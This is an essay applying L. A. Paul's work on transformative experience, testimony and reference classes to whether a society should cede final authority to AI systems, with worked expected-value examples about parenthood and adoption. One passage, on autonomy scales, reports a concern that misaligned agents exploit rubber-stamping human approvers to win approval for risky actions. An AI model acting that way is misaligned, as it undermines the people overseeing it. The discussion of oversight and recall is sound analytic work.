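# Testimony and reference classes in deciding whether to cede control to AI

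## Transformative choices and what it would mean to cede control to AI

A transformative experience teaches a person something she could not have learned without it and changes her core preferences. The philosopher L. A. Paul gave the term this meaning in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, and philosophers have argued since about whether anyone can rationally choose such an experience. Having a first child is the standard example. People facing such a choice usually ask someone who has already made it. Giving AI systems final authority over decisions that bind people may be the same kind of choice, but there is nobody to ask because no one has lived under such an arrangement.

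Paul's own example, from "Becoming a Vampire", the opening chapter of her book, is a one-time offer to become a vampire. The change is painless and permanent. It brings strength, speed and new senses, but vampires must drink blood and avoid sunlight. All of the chooser's friends, whose interests and lives were much like the chooser's, have already accepted. They say that modern vampires drink the blood of cows and chickens and that they would never go back, and they urge the chooser to join them. They also say they can't really explain what it is like, because a human has to become a vampire to know.

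Paul grants that the friends' unanimous reports carry some information, but she thinks it is incomplete and doesn't settle the matter. The friends are now vampires, so their enthusiasm reflects vampire preferences, while the chooser still has human ones. When she retold the case in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) added that vampires have a reputation for manipulation, and that the bite itself may have twisted what the friends want.

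### Two kinds of transformation

The vampire's bite changes both what the person knows, which Paul calls epistemic transformation, and what she cares about, which Paul calls personal transformation.

To illustrate the change in knowledge, Paul borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a neuroscientist who knows all the science of colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she walks out and sees something red, she learns for the first time what seeing red is like. Paul's talk *The Transformative Experience* (2014) gives a more ordinary example, the first taste of durian, a pungent Southeast Asian fruit that some people love and others find repulsive. No description lets a newcomer know how it will taste to her. But the stakes are low, and someone choosing breakfast in Thailand can reasonably flip a coin.

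Nobody should flip a coin to decide whether to have a new kind of experience that will also replace her core preferences. Paul thinks parenthood is such an experience for most people, and emigrating or joining the military can be one too. Whether an experience is transformative depends on the person, since it has to be new to her. Some parents also find that their preferences stay largely the same, though they could not have known this beforehand.

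### Paul's argument

The ordinary account of rational choice runs on expected value. The chooser lists the possible outcomes of an act, multiplies the value of each by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the act with the highest total. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, in its entry *Transformative Experience*, works through a $100 bet on a football team with a 50% chance of winning, where a win pays $105:

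0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × (−100) = 2.50

Not betting is worth zero, so someone who maximises expected value takes the bet. Calculating expected value requires both probabilities and values. A bettor is told the values, but someone making a life choice has to supply them herself. Much of what she has to assess is what Paul calls subjective value, the value an outcome has for a person because of what it is like to live it.

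*What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul 2015) applies this to a couple deciding whether to have a child. The argument below includes a premise about imagination that Paul spells out in her book.

1. To choose rationally, a person must be able to give at least rough values to the outcomes of her options.
2. In choices like this one, she cares about what each outcome would be like to live, so she must value that.
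3. She finds that value by imagining herself in the outcome, and she can imagine only kinds of experience she has already had.
4. A transformative outcome is a kind of experience she has not had.

So she cannot give the outcome a value, and cannot rationally choose it based on what it would be like. She cannot rationally refuse it on that basis either, since refusing also requires comparing it with the alternative. Even if she guesses right, Paul claims that she had no grounds for the guess when she made it.

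Paul argues that this differs from ordinary uncertainty because the chooser doesn't know the values of the outcomes. Decision theorists have rules for people who lack probabilities, such as maximin, which tells the chooser to take the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but these rules still need those values. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite gains little by dividing the future into "it tastes delicious" and "it tastes disgusting", because she doesn't know how intense either would be.

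Personal transformation adds a different difficulty, which would remain even if the values were available. Paul's talk describes a person who is happy without children and learns, from every study and every friend, that parents come to rate parenthood far above their old lives. She gives parenthood a low value now but would give it a high one as a parent. If she chooses by the higher value, she overrides what she now cares about in favour of a person who does not yet exist, but if she keeps to her present preferences, she ignores the best evidence about how satisfied she would be. She cannot use an expected-value calculation to decide which of these preferences to enter into it.

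The scope of Paul's argument depends on its assumptions, three of which Villiger (2024) identifies in *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate. Paul assumes that values and probabilities are real mental states that a person consults when deliberating, that the chooser can't leave out subjective value, and that she must find that value by mental simulation. Critics have challenged each assumption. Some say that standard decision theory can treat transformative choices as decisions with a great deal of uncertainty. Others say that people should make life choices by what is objectively worthwhile and fits their commitments, or that people can imagine more than Paul allows. Still others give the testimony reply, which holds that evaluative testimony, meaning reports of how good or bad an experience was, is enough to choose on.

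Paul's own solution is to choose according to whether one wants to discover who one will become. Villiger notes the objection that if the unknown subjective value of an outcome can always outweigh its other values, it can presumably outweigh the value of discovery too.

### A scale of authority

Whether AI governance counts as a transformative choice depends on what people would be handing over. Engineers have graded the authority of machines for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman reproduces the scale in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). At one level, the computer gives the human a limited time to veto an action before it acts. Near the top, it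 informs the human only if it decides to, and at the highest level it decides everything and ignores the human. Shneiderman objects that a single scale like this makes it look as if more automation must mean less human control, when designers can aim for a lot of both. His objection matters here because a system can do nearly all the work in some domain while people remain able to stop it.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a newer scale for AI agents, meaning software that takes actions as well as producing text. It sorts them by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The paper treats the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Even the observer, who has no say in what the agent does, keeps an emergency off-switch, so the top of the scale still falls short of ceding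 control. The scale also covers only the user who asked for the agent's services, not anyone else whom the agent's decisions might bind.

For questions about government, a coarser scale with the power of recall built in is more useful.

| Step | What the AI system does | What people keep | Who has lived with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Suggests what to do | The decision and the action | Anyone who has asked a chatbot for a recommendation |
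| Execution | Carries out a task that a person has set | The choice of goal, and the power to stop the work | Users of agents that write code or operate a web browser |
| Decision with a human veto | Decides matters that bind people | The power to overrule a decision and to withdraw the authority | People whose loan or benefit applications software has decided |
| Decision without practical recall | Decides with final authority | No practical power to overrule it or take the authority back | No one |

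Only the last row describes ceding control. The rows above it describe delegation, which means letting another agent decide or act while keeping the power to overrule it and end the arrangement.

The boundary between the last two rows is less sharp than it looks in the table. People can retain a formal veto after they have stopped using it. Feng and colleagues worry about approvers who rubber-stamp whatever the agent proposes, and about misaligned agents (agents whose aims conflict with their users') that exploit this inattention to win approval for risky actions. Users may also fail to recognise when a veto is needed. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when a human had to take over from the agent. A society could therefore lose the power of recall without having voted to give it up. The encyclopedia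 entry on transformative experience describes love as a similarly gradual change, in which no single coffee or dinner transforms anyone, but after some decades a person has ended up somewhere she could not have imagined.

Whether someone has a veto also depends on their position. A claimant who loses her benefits to an automated decision and can find no official willing to review the case has no veto, though the agency that runs the software does. She knows something about being bound by a machine's decision, probably more than any programmer does, but she has not lived in a society where nobody could switch the system off.

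Ceding control to AI is plausibly transformative in Paul's sense, though nobody can show this in advance. Part of the experience might be familiar to people who have lived under rulers they could not remove. Other parts, such as knowing that no human has the final say, seem new. Core preferences might also change, because people who no longer make collective decisions might come to care less about making them, or much more.

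Paul also points out that a person can sometimes undo an action without being able to undo how the experience changed her. An emigrant can fly home, for instance, but living abroad will still have changed her. Ceding control is by definition an irreversible arrangement, whereas delegation is not. But a long period of delegation could still change people enough that they no longer want the authority back.

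### Who could testify

In the vampire story, each friend made the choice, lives with the result, and remembers life before it. With AI, these roles are split among three possible witnesses.

One source of testimony is a person who has handed a task or decision to an AI system. She can compare her life before and after, including how much time she saved, what mistakes were made, and whether she misses doing the work herself. But she chose the arrangement and can usually leave it, so she can't tell us what it is like to be forced into one, or how her decision affected others. For example, we learn very little about how an automated hiring system affects applicants from a manager who is delighted with it.

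Another source of testimony is the person subject to the resulting decisions. She may never have agreed to the arrangement, and she may not know that software was involved until something goes wrong. She can report whether the decisions seemed fair and what happened when she objected. Her position is closer to the one most people would be in if a society ceded control, since few of them would have handed over the authority themselves.

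A person raised under the arrangement knows it as ordinary life, which the other two cannot, and if the arrangement were permanent, nearly everyone would eventually be in her position. But she can't compare it with life before. Her contentment might show that the arrangement is good, or it might be an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to her circumstances. She is like a child born to vampires who, unlike the vampires in Paul's example, would have no human life to remember. No one has yet been raised under AI authority that humans cannot revoke, and the nearest human analogue is probably a generation born under an administration that its parents did not choose and could not dismiss.

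### Choosing for oneself and choosing for others

Paul's argument concerns an individual deciding about her own life. Paul sets aside moral considerations and impersonal ones, such as the effect of a birth on the environment. Someone who lets an AI system plan her career or manage her savings is in roughly the same position, because the consequences fall mostly on her and she can ask what she wants her life to be like.

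A legislature has no inner life to project into the future. It is supposed to weigh safety, rights and fairness, and it can assess some of these without anyone imagining what it would be like to live with the outcome. That weakens the premise that the choice depends on subjective value, but the problem remains. A legislature should surely also care about what life would be like for the governed, and its members cannot imagine that on behalf of millions of people, just as the prospective parent cannot imagine it for herself. Unlike the vampire's friends, who chose only for themselves, legislators would also bind citizens who voted against the change and children not yet born.

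A natural way to judge a public decision is to ask whether it leaves people better off in their own judgment. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that this test gives no unique answer when a law or policy leads people into transformative experiences, because people might be happy with the result either way. Applied to AI, the argument implies that a population might approve of its choice whether it had ceded control or refused, so its later approval would not show which choice was better. Paul and Sunstein allow that an independent measure of welfare might settle the question, though they see serious questions about whether the two lives can be compared on one scale.

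### Reference classes

Anyone who consults other people's experience also has to decide whose experience is relevant. A reference class is the group of past cases whose frequencies a person uses to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case. The encyclopedia entry gives an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss, with invented numbers. Suppose half of the people who give birth describe the experience as miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A pregnant woman might conclude from the first figure that her own chance is 50%. If she plans to decline an epidural, that figure comes from the wrong group. If she hasn't decided, she doesn't yet know which figure applies to her.

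The chooser's friends who have already become vampires are also a reference class. It appears to be a very good one, since they were all once much like the chooser and all approve of the change. For ceding control to AI, the obvious reference class would be societies that have already done it. No society has, so any estimate has to use frequencies from cases that are only partly similar.

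## The argument that other people's reports are enough

Paul argues that because nobody can know beforehand what a transformative experience will be like, nobody can know how good it will be for them. The testimony reply rejects this inference. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) defend the reply at length in *Expecting the Unexpected*, and the philosophers Elizabeth Harman and Richard Pettigrew have each defended a version of it. They can all accept that the experience is unimaginable in advance. They claim that the chooser can still use other people's reports to estimate how much she would value it, which is all that an expected-value calculation requires.

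### What an experience is like and how good it is

Dougherty and colleagues return to Mary, the colour scientist in the black-and-white room, and suppose that she prefers sugar to salt while her prison guard prefers salt to sugar. The taste of sugar might be exactly the same for both of them and still be worth more to Mary. What an experience is like and how valuable it is are therefore separate facts, and a person might learn one without the other.

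People seem to rely on other people's reports all the time to judge experiences they haven't had. Someone who has never given birth doesn't know what a long labour is like, and hardly anyone knows what a year of solitary confinement is like, but people can easily see that both are bad. Even someone with no idea what torture is like would be right to refuse a couple of dollars to undergo it.

Dougherty and colleagues also think that Paul's argument rules out far too much. Suppose Mary leaves her room and someone asks her on a date. There is a small chance that saying yes will eventually make her a parent. Expected-value reasoning needs a value for that outcome however unlikely it is, so if Mary can't supply one, she can't rationally decide about the date. Almost any decision has some chance of leading to a new kind of experience. Paul has since narrowed her argument to high-stakes choices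 where the testimony conflicts and the chooser's core preferences will also change.

### Three routes to the value

Testimony is the most direct way to learn the value of an experience one has never had. In a case called Mystery Closet, Mary reads about a funfair where visitors can step into a closet and have an extremely rare experience. Entry is free, and all of the thousands of customers who have gone in say they greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it too, so it is rational for her to go in.

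Reports usually conflict, as they do in a case called Durian. Mary reads that half of the people who eat durian quite like it and the other half find it slightly nauseating. She should then give herself a 50% chance of liking it. Whether she should eat some depends on her attitude to risk, but she has the information she needs to decide. According to Dougherty and colleagues, Paul told them that she accepts testimony as a rational basis for choice in both cases. She thinks the problem arises when people differ widely in how they value an outcome, as they do with parenthood.

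Behaviour can also reveal the value of an experience, without anyone describing it. In Dog on the Beach, a dog named Sparky dives into the sea after a tennis ball and chases a seagull, wagging his tail throughout. Anyone can see that he is having a good time, even though nobody knows what it is like to be him. Similarly, a lifelong teetotaller can tell that a laughing drunk is enjoying herself, and someone who has never been depressed can tell that a friend who has stopped eating and seeing people is suffering. Behaviour is harder to fake than a recommendation, but it is easy to misread. People under a strict ruler may look calm because they are content or because complaining is dangerous.

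The last route is to reason from one's own similar experiences. Paul had used Vegemite, an Australian spread, as an example of a taste that nobody can know without trying it. Dougherty and colleagues reply that Mary can read that it is intensely salty and savoury, so it resembles soy sauce, parmesan and anchovies. If all of those have revolted her, she probably won't like Vegemite. Similarly, they argue that a childless kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children and doesn't much mind the messy parts has some grounds for predicting how he would take to being a parent.

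Paul answers that the resemblance isn't close enough. In *Transformative experiences*, a 2015 online discussion with the psychologist Paul Bloom and the statistician Andrew Gelman, she says that babysitting or having nieces doesn't prepare anyone for parenthood, because a parent's attachment to a particular child is what transforms her. Paul seems right that such experiences don't give the chooser full knowledge, but the chooser may not need it. *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* defends the view that knowing what an experience is like comes in degrees. If so, someone who knows too little to imagine parenthood properly can still know enough to estimate its value.

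### Sparse and messy evidence

Dougherty and colleagues concede that real evidence rarely looks like Mystery Closet. In a more realistic version of the durian case, Mary reads in a guidebook that many people consider durian a delicacy while a minority find it disgusting. A pen pal calls it the king of fruits, and her prison guards say it's no big deal either way. Mary doesn't know how many people were consulted for the guidebook, whether the majority is 90% or barely over half, or how much pleasure the pen pal's praise should lead her to expect.

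The philosopher Adam Elga gives an extreme example of this problem. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary. Some philosophers, though not Elga, say that a person in this position should adopt a range of probabilities. But a range can leave her unable to decide. If liking durian is worth 1 to Mary and disliking it is worth −1, and she thinks her chance of liking it is somewhere between 40% and 70%, the expected value of eating it is somewhere between −0.2 and 0.4, so she can't tell whether eating it is better than leaving it alone.

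They insist that none of this difficulty comes from the newness of the experience, since everyone knows what finding toothpaste is like. They also distinguish not knowing what a particular experience is like from not knowing which experience one will have. Paul's chooser might discover as a vampire that she can't stand chicken blood and craves human blood, which vampire society frowns on. Not knowing whether that will happen is the second kind of uncertainty, which decision theory exists to handle. They grant two further problems, which they also consider familiar. A person may be unable to compare, on one scale, the freedom to pursue her own projects with the joy of watching a child grow up, and decision theory doesn't say how much weight her future preferences should get now.

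This is a good answer to Paul's claim that new experiences pose a special problem for decision theory, but it is much less helpful to the person who has to decide. If her evidence is too thin to support any estimate, she still can't make one, even if the problem is a familiar one. That matters a great deal for ceding control to AI, where there is almost no evidence.

### Harman and the parents who are glad

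In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) doubts that parenthood is as unimaginable as Paul says. She had sometimes felt parental toward her sister, who is seven years younger, and she had watched a close friend raise a baby whom she came to love. Having her own child felt much as she had imagined. But she argues that testimony would be enough even for someone who couldn't imagine parenthood at all.

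Harman's example is a mysterious box that many people have opened. All of them report an amazing new experience and are glad they opened it. They don't seem deluded, and she can see that each now appears to lead a more fulfilling life. A second box has left everyone who opened it with a horrible experience and a lasting loss of happiness. She can rationally open the first and leave the second shut without knowing anything about what is inside either. Her evidence is stronger than testimony alone, since she has also seen how people's lives went afterwards.

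Harman then imagines a woman named Cecile who can't picture the devotion, the sleeplessness or the lack of free time that parents describe. She can ask parents what has been good and bad about having children, and ask people who have lived long lives without children what has been good and bad about not having them. A trusted adviser might tell her that most people with her personality and in her situation have richer lives as parents.

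Some of what Cecile hears may be wrong. Harman points out that for a long time people did not openly discuss how common postpartum depression was. She thinks bad information would make Cecile's decision worse without making it irrational, because what is rational depends on the evidence a person has. That is fair to Cecile, but it would be little comfort to a society that had rationally ceded control based on misleading reports and could not take it back.

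An honest parent can also mislead Cecile. Harman's worry begins with the idea that expecting to be glad you did something is usually a good reason to do it, as when a student studies tonight because she expects to be glad tomorrow that she did. But suppose a fourteen-year-old girl sees that her friends adore their babies, and reasons that if she has a baby now, she will love it and be glad she had it. She may well be right about how she will feel, but this is still a terrible argument for having a baby at fourteen.

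The exam matters more than a night at the cinema both before and after the student decides, so her later gladness reflects a reason she already has. The girl doesn't yet have a baby to love. Once she does, her love will make it reasonable to be glad of the child, even if her own life has gone worse as a result. So a parent who says that having a child was the best thing that ever happened to her may be expressing love for her child rather than comparing her life with the one she would otherwise have had. Harman sees the same pattern in some deaf adults who are glad to have grown up deaf. They can reasonably be attached to who they are even if a cure in childhood would have made their lives better.

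Harman's answer is to ask people for their reasons. A mother who says that she wouldn't otherwise have had her son tells Cecile little about whether parenthood is a good choice. But the mother might also be able to say what she gained, what she gave up and what her life would probably have been like without a child, and conclude that her life is richer for having one. Harman thinks Cecile can rely on that conclusion. Many people can make both kinds of judgement at once. For example, a woman who had a child as a teenager may say that she shouldn't have, but that she wouldn't change a thing now.

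The worry is more serious when a change affects a whole society. Large social changes influence who meets whom and when they have children, so a few generations after a society had ceded control, nearly everyone in it would exist only because of that decision. If they were glad it happened, that alone would count for very little.

### Pettigrew's calculation

Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, shows how to put reports like these into an expected-value calculation. He considers someone deciding whether to apply to adopt a child. Ordinarily she would list two possibilities, that her application succeeds and that it fails, but she would then get stuck because she doesn't know what value to give success.

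Pettigrew splits success into several possibilities, one for each value that parenthood might have for her. One of them is "I succeed, and parenthood is worth 10 to me", which has a value of 10 by definition. Only the probabilities are now unknown, and she can gather evidence about those in the usual way, for instance by asking parents. She can therefore treat her ignorance about herself as ordinary uncertainty, like her uncertainty about the adoption agency.

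He supposes, with invented figures, that parents fall into three groups. If the applicant has no other information and is sure to succeed, she can use each group's share of parents as her probability of ending up in it.

| Value of being a parent | Share of parents | Value × share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 60% | 1.8 |
| −12 | 30% | −3.6 |
| **Expected value** | | **−0.8** |

If staying childless is worth zero, she shouldn't apply, even though 70% of parents are happy with the result. A choice can be justified without a majority of good outcomes, and even a large majority isn't always enough, because it also matters how bad the bad outcomes are.

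The same calculation can include uncertainty about the agency. If her application had a 12% chance of success, and failing were no worse than never applying, the expected value of applying would be 0.12 × (−0.8), or −0.096. She still shouldn't apply, but her expected loss is smaller than if she were certain to succeed.

The result depends heavily on parents' honesty. Suppose a fifth of the unhappiest parents were too embarrassed to admit it and said parenthood was worth 3 to them. The reported shares would then be 10%, 66% and 24%, and the expected value would be +0.1, so false answers from six parents in a hundred would reverse the recommendation. The calculation also assumes that a 10 means the same thing to every parent and would mean the same to her, which is the problem Mary had with the king of fruits. Finally, it assumes that parents in general are the right group to consult, which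 the philosopher Sarah Moss disputes in an objection discussed in the next section.

This deals only with the applicant's ignorance of her future values, but her preferences may also change. In an earlier paper, *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew proposes that she take a weighted sum of the values she holds at different times. Suppose she now values adopting at 2 and staying childless at 5, but as a parent she would value having adopted at 9. If she gives her present and future selves equal weight, adopting scores 5.5, which is higher than the 5 for staying childless. If she gives her present self three-quarters of the weight, adopting scores 3.75, which is lower.

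Pettigrew doesn't claim to know the right weights. Giving less weight to very different future selves seems sensible to someone on the left who suspects she will drift to the right and doesn't want to vote that way now. But it seems narrow-minded to dismiss the values one would have as a parent merely because one doesn't have them yet. Testimony from parents wouldn't settle this, because they can report only how much they value parenthood, not how much a childless person should defer to them.

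### Is the choice still one's own?

Paul accepts that a chooser can divide up the possibilities as Pettigrew suggests and assign probabilities to them, but she objects to where the probabilities come from. Someone choosing between chocolate and strawberry ice cream remembers both and can consult her own tastes, but someone who chooses parenthood based on a survey is consulting other people's. In a passage from her book that Pettigrew quotes, Paul warns against a future "determined by Big Data or Big Morality". She thinks a person who decides this way gives up her own point of view, which makes the choice inauthentic.

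She illustrates this with two women. Sally has always thought that a child would make her happy but decides against having one because the data indicate otherwise. Anne has always thought that a child would make her miserable but has one because the data indicate that she'll be happy. Paul finds both decisions bizarre. Dougherty and colleagues disagree because they think that each woman has found new evidence about a question of fact, how far parenthood would satisfy her preferences, and has changed her mind accordingly.

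Pettigrew defends a similar answer with a test. Suppose a survey finds that 70% of people value being a parent highly, and the chooser gives herself a 70% chance of valuing it highly. If she then learned that the people surveyed have drastically different values from hers in every other part of life, she would stop relying on the survey. This discovery wouldn't matter if she were deferring to the majority, since the majority view hasn't changed. It matters because she was using other people's values as evidence about her own. So she isn't acting on values that aren't hers, unlike someone who obeys a moral code she doesn't believe in.

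Dougherty and colleagues add that a decision can be "first-personal" because it involves imagining oneself in the outcome or because it aims at satisfying one's own desires. They think authenticity plausibly requires the second and has nothing to do with the first. Mary is not untrue to herself if she enters the Mystery Closet because other people loved it.

These answers seem to me to defeat the charge that someone who relies on testimony ignores her own values.

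They do less well against the version of the objection in Paul's *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019). She grants that expert advice and testimony fill the gap in one sense, because they supply values that the chooser can't find for herself. But she asks us to suppose that everyone who has a frontal lobotomy is happy and content afterwards, and that experts predict the same for the next patient. That would be no reason to have one. If the change itself produces the approval, as with the vampires' enthusiasm, the approval isn't independent evidence that the change is good.

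A defender of testimony can say that nobody has to rely on lobotomy patients' reports, since anyone can observe what the patients have lost. Harman's advice to ask for reasons would also help, because a patient who couldn't compare her two lives would fail that test. Neither reply works as well for the vampires, who are articulate, remember being human and have lost nothing obvious except the ability to go out in daylight. In their case, the dispute is about whether the human's or the vampire's preferences should count, which Pettigrew's weights don't settle.

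Paul makes a similar distinction in the discussion with Bloom and Gelman. When someone can't tell by introspection whether she'll like something, such as a new food that all her friends recommend, she should go by the testimony. Even when her introspection conflicts with good data, she should normally go by the data. The exception is a choice that would change who she is, because she can't learn from the data whether she will be happier or will merely have been replaced by someone who is happy.

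### When officials choose for a population

The demand for authenticity applies to people making choices about their own lives, and it is hard to see why it should apply to people choosing for others. Pettigrew describes a doctor choosing a treatment that cured 98% of patients in trials and made 2% severely worse. He notes that ideas like alienation and authenticity don't apply to her decision as they do to a choice about one's own future. She would be a bad doctor if she ignored the trials and tried to imagine how the treatment would feel to her. Similarly, when an official is deciding whether software should rule on benefit claims, claimants' reports about such a system elsewhere are better evidence than the official's own feelings about it.

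Paul seems open to this. Gelman objects that having a child is usually a joint decision, and that even a group of two typically has to justify its choices. Paul replies that a decision becomes less individual as the group making it grows, until no single person's perspective plays much of a role. She compares this to letting experts decide, and says the matter deserves more attention.

So the authenticity objection mostly doesn't apply to officials, but they face a problem that someone choosing only for herself doesn't. Paul (2020, *American Journal of Bioethics*) describes a patient, Mrs Black, who does not want a treatment now but would want it after having it. She has no higher-order preference that could resolve the conflict, so someone has to decide whether her present or later preference counts. An official who cedes control over people's present objections, on the grounds that they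 will come to approve, puts a future population's preferences above the present one's. Paul and Sunstein's point about later approval also applies here, since people might have been equally happy if she had refused. The objection to this official is that she lacked the authority to make that choice for them, whether or not it was authentic.

A referendum would partly revive the authenticity objection, because each voter would be deciding about her own life and could worry that she was relying on strangers' reports instead of her own judgement. She could give Pettigrew's answer to that worry. But her vote, like the official's decision, would also bind other people.

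### What the reply needs

Mystery Closet is persuasive because Mary's witnesses have no obvious faults. The cases above suggest five conditions that witnesses must meet before a chooser can rely on them.

1. **They exist.** Someone has to have made the change and be available to report on it.
2. **They resemble the chooser.** Before the change, they should have had values and circumstances like hers. Pettigrew's survey became useless once the respondents turned out to value everything else differently.
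3. **They report sincerely.** A few embarrassed parents were enough to reverse the result of his calculation, and vampires have a reputation for manipulation.
4. **They can compare both states.** They need to know what life was like before, and to judge the two lives on their merits instead of voicing an attachment to the one they have.
5. **They underwent the same change.** Rave reviews of one closet say nothing about the closet next door.

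The vampire's friends clearly meet the first, second and fifth conditions. Their sincerity is in doubt, and they compare the two lives using preferences that the bite gave them. How sincere real people are, and how well they compare two lives, are empirical questions, and there are data on the accuracy of such reports. Even if witnesses met all five conditions, the chooser would still have to decide how much weight to give to preferences she doesn't yet have.

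In the case of ceding control to AI, the reply fails the first condition because nobody has done it. There are therefore no witnesses whose resemblance, sincerity or ability to compare we could check. People who have only delegated decisions to AI can't serve as witnesses to ceding control, because they fail the fifth condition. In her reply to the symposium, Paul gives an AI that surpasses humans at everything as an example of a choice where people know that they don't know what they would be getting.

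That leaves observed behaviour and similar experiences, but neither applies fully here. Watching Sparky is informative because Sparky is actually on the beach. Nobody can watch people living under AI authority that they can't revoke, so observers have to study people in arrangements that are only similar, such as claimants whose benefits depend on software or populations under governors they could not dismiss. Those people's testimony can count again on the same basis, as evidence about a similar experience.

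The argument then depends on how similar these arrangements are, and the Vegemite case helps less here than it seems to. Mary knew that Vegemite was salty and savoury because people who had tasted it had described it. Nobody can describe life under AI authority in that way. Anyone who compares it to life under a foreign governor has to argue from features visible from outside, such as who makes the decisions and whether anyone can appeal against them or remove the decision-maker.

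## Choosing a reference class when the class is empty

Anyone who compares ceding control to AI with living under a foreign governor puts the two in the same reference class. Ceding control could also be grouped with having software decide one's loan application, or with emigrating to a country one can never leave, and people may have fared very differently in each class. Choosing between classes is hard even when they all contain many cases, and the class that best fits ceding control to AI contains none.

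### One case, many classes

The logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen and benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis. His chance of benefiting is at most 10% if his doctor classes him with the English, and 90% if she classes him with the tuberculosis patients. Both statistics can be true, and she can't choose between them by picking the narrower group, because neither group contains the other.

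The usual advice, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For Smith that might be consumptive Englishmen. But his doctor may have records of only four such patients, and Smith is also fifty, a smoker and a poor sailor. Each detail she adds makes the class more like him but smaller, until it contains only Smith, who hasn't gone yet and so has no outcome to count.

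Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem arises on every account of probability that is useful for making decisions, not only on those that define probability as a frequency. If a probability is just a degree of belief, Smith's doctor can be 60% confident that he'll benefit without mentioning any class. But she will want to know what to base that confidence on, and then she has to choose between the classes again. Hájek thinks probabilities are always conditional, so Smith has one chance of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive, but no unconditional chance. That removes a puzzle about what probability is, but the doctor still needs to know which condition to use. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes the same point about medicine today. A doctor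 who treats a probability as her own degree of belief still has to decide which facts about the patient should constrain it.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for any single individual. For example, an insurer with two models that disagree about thousands of customers can wait and see which model did better on those customers. A society deciding whether to give up control permanently can't do this, because it makes the decision only once.

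### Moss's objection

Sarah Moss thinks the reference class problem can make statistics unfit to act on. In her book *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), she argues that a degree of belief can be knowledge, just as an ordinary belief can, and that it gives someone a reason to act only if it is knowledge. MacFarlane (2019) explains the idea in *On Probabilistic Knowledge* with one of her examples. The organisers of a rodeo know that 60% of the crowd climbed the fence to avoid paying. A claim in a civil court only has to be more likely true than not, yet it seems wrong for the organisers to sue Elwood, a spectator they picked at random. Moss's explanation is that they are justified in being 60% confident that Elwood climbed the fence, but they don't know that he is 60% likely to have done it, because they can't rule out that he is an exception.

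Pettigrew gives the example of a stranger who meets him and might put his chance of dying in the next year at 0.7%, because about 0.7% of living people will die in that time. But the stranger can see that Pettigrew is a man and knows that he is 35, and can't rule out that the death rate is quite different among men or among 35-year-olds. Moss compares the stranger to a traveller who stops in front of a real barn in a district full of painted barn fronts. The traveller correctly believes that it is a barn, but he doesn't know it, because he couldn't have told it from a fake.

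The would-be adopter from the previous section is in the stranger's position. Applying had an expected value of −0.8 based on the figures for all parents. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fifth of all parents have a lot of family support nearby, and that these parents are much happier with the result.

| Reference class | Value 10 | Value 3 | Value −12 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
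| All parents | 10% | 60% | 30% | −0.8 |
| Parents with family support | 20% | 70% | 10% | 2.9 |
| All other parents | 7.5% | 57.5% | 35% | −1.7 |

If staying childless is worth zero, only people with family support should apply. An applicant who had seen only the top row would get the wrong advice if she had family support. If she didn't, she would get the right advice but underestimate how badly things were likely to go.

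Moss says such an applicant should consider every set of probabilities compatible with what she knows. What she may then do depends on which decision theory she uses. On a permissive theory, she may take any option that is best on at least one of those sets, so she may either apply or stay childless. On a strict theory, she may take an option only if it is best on all of them, so neither is permissible. Moss accepts that people can use plain statistics when little is at stake, as when choosing between two unfamiliar spreads for toast, because the alternative reference classes don't matter then.

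### Pettigrew's replies

Pettigrew first objects that Moss can't be defending what Paul had in mind, since Paul's worry was about choosing one's own future. Consider a doctor who relies on trials with a 98% cure rate but can't rule out that her patient belongs to a subgroup in which the treatment often fails. Because the illness is serious, the 98% figure isn't a reason to prescribe the treatment by Moss's standard. Yet the doctor is choosing for someone else, and the case doesn't depend on a new kind of experience.

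This makes Moss's objection more important for public decisions. Officials could mostly ignore the worry about authenticity because they weren't choosing only for themselves, but they can't ignore Moss's objection. A minister who reads that 80% of people in another country approve of having software decide benefit claims still has to ask whether her own population is an exception.

Pettigrew also thinks that Moss has misdiagnosed what is wrong. Suppose he sees Craig in a supermarket, knowing that Craig has an identical twin and that he can't tell the two apart. He isn't justified in believing that it's Craig, let alone able to know it, because he is aware that it could be the twin and can't rule that out. The same goes for an applicant who copies her probabilities from the figures for all parents when she is aware of subgroups that might differ. Her mistake is an ordinary lack of justification,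 which can be explained without a theory of probabilistic knowledge.

This seems to make things worse for testimony, but an applicant can do better than copy one set of figures. She can include her uncertainty about the subgroups in the calculation. Suppose she has family support and has never seen separate figures for parents like her. From what she knows about parenting, she thinks there is a 25% chance that they follow the better distribution in the table and a 75% chance that they are like parents in general. The expected value of applying is then

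0.25 × 2.9 + 0.75 × (−0.8) = 0.125

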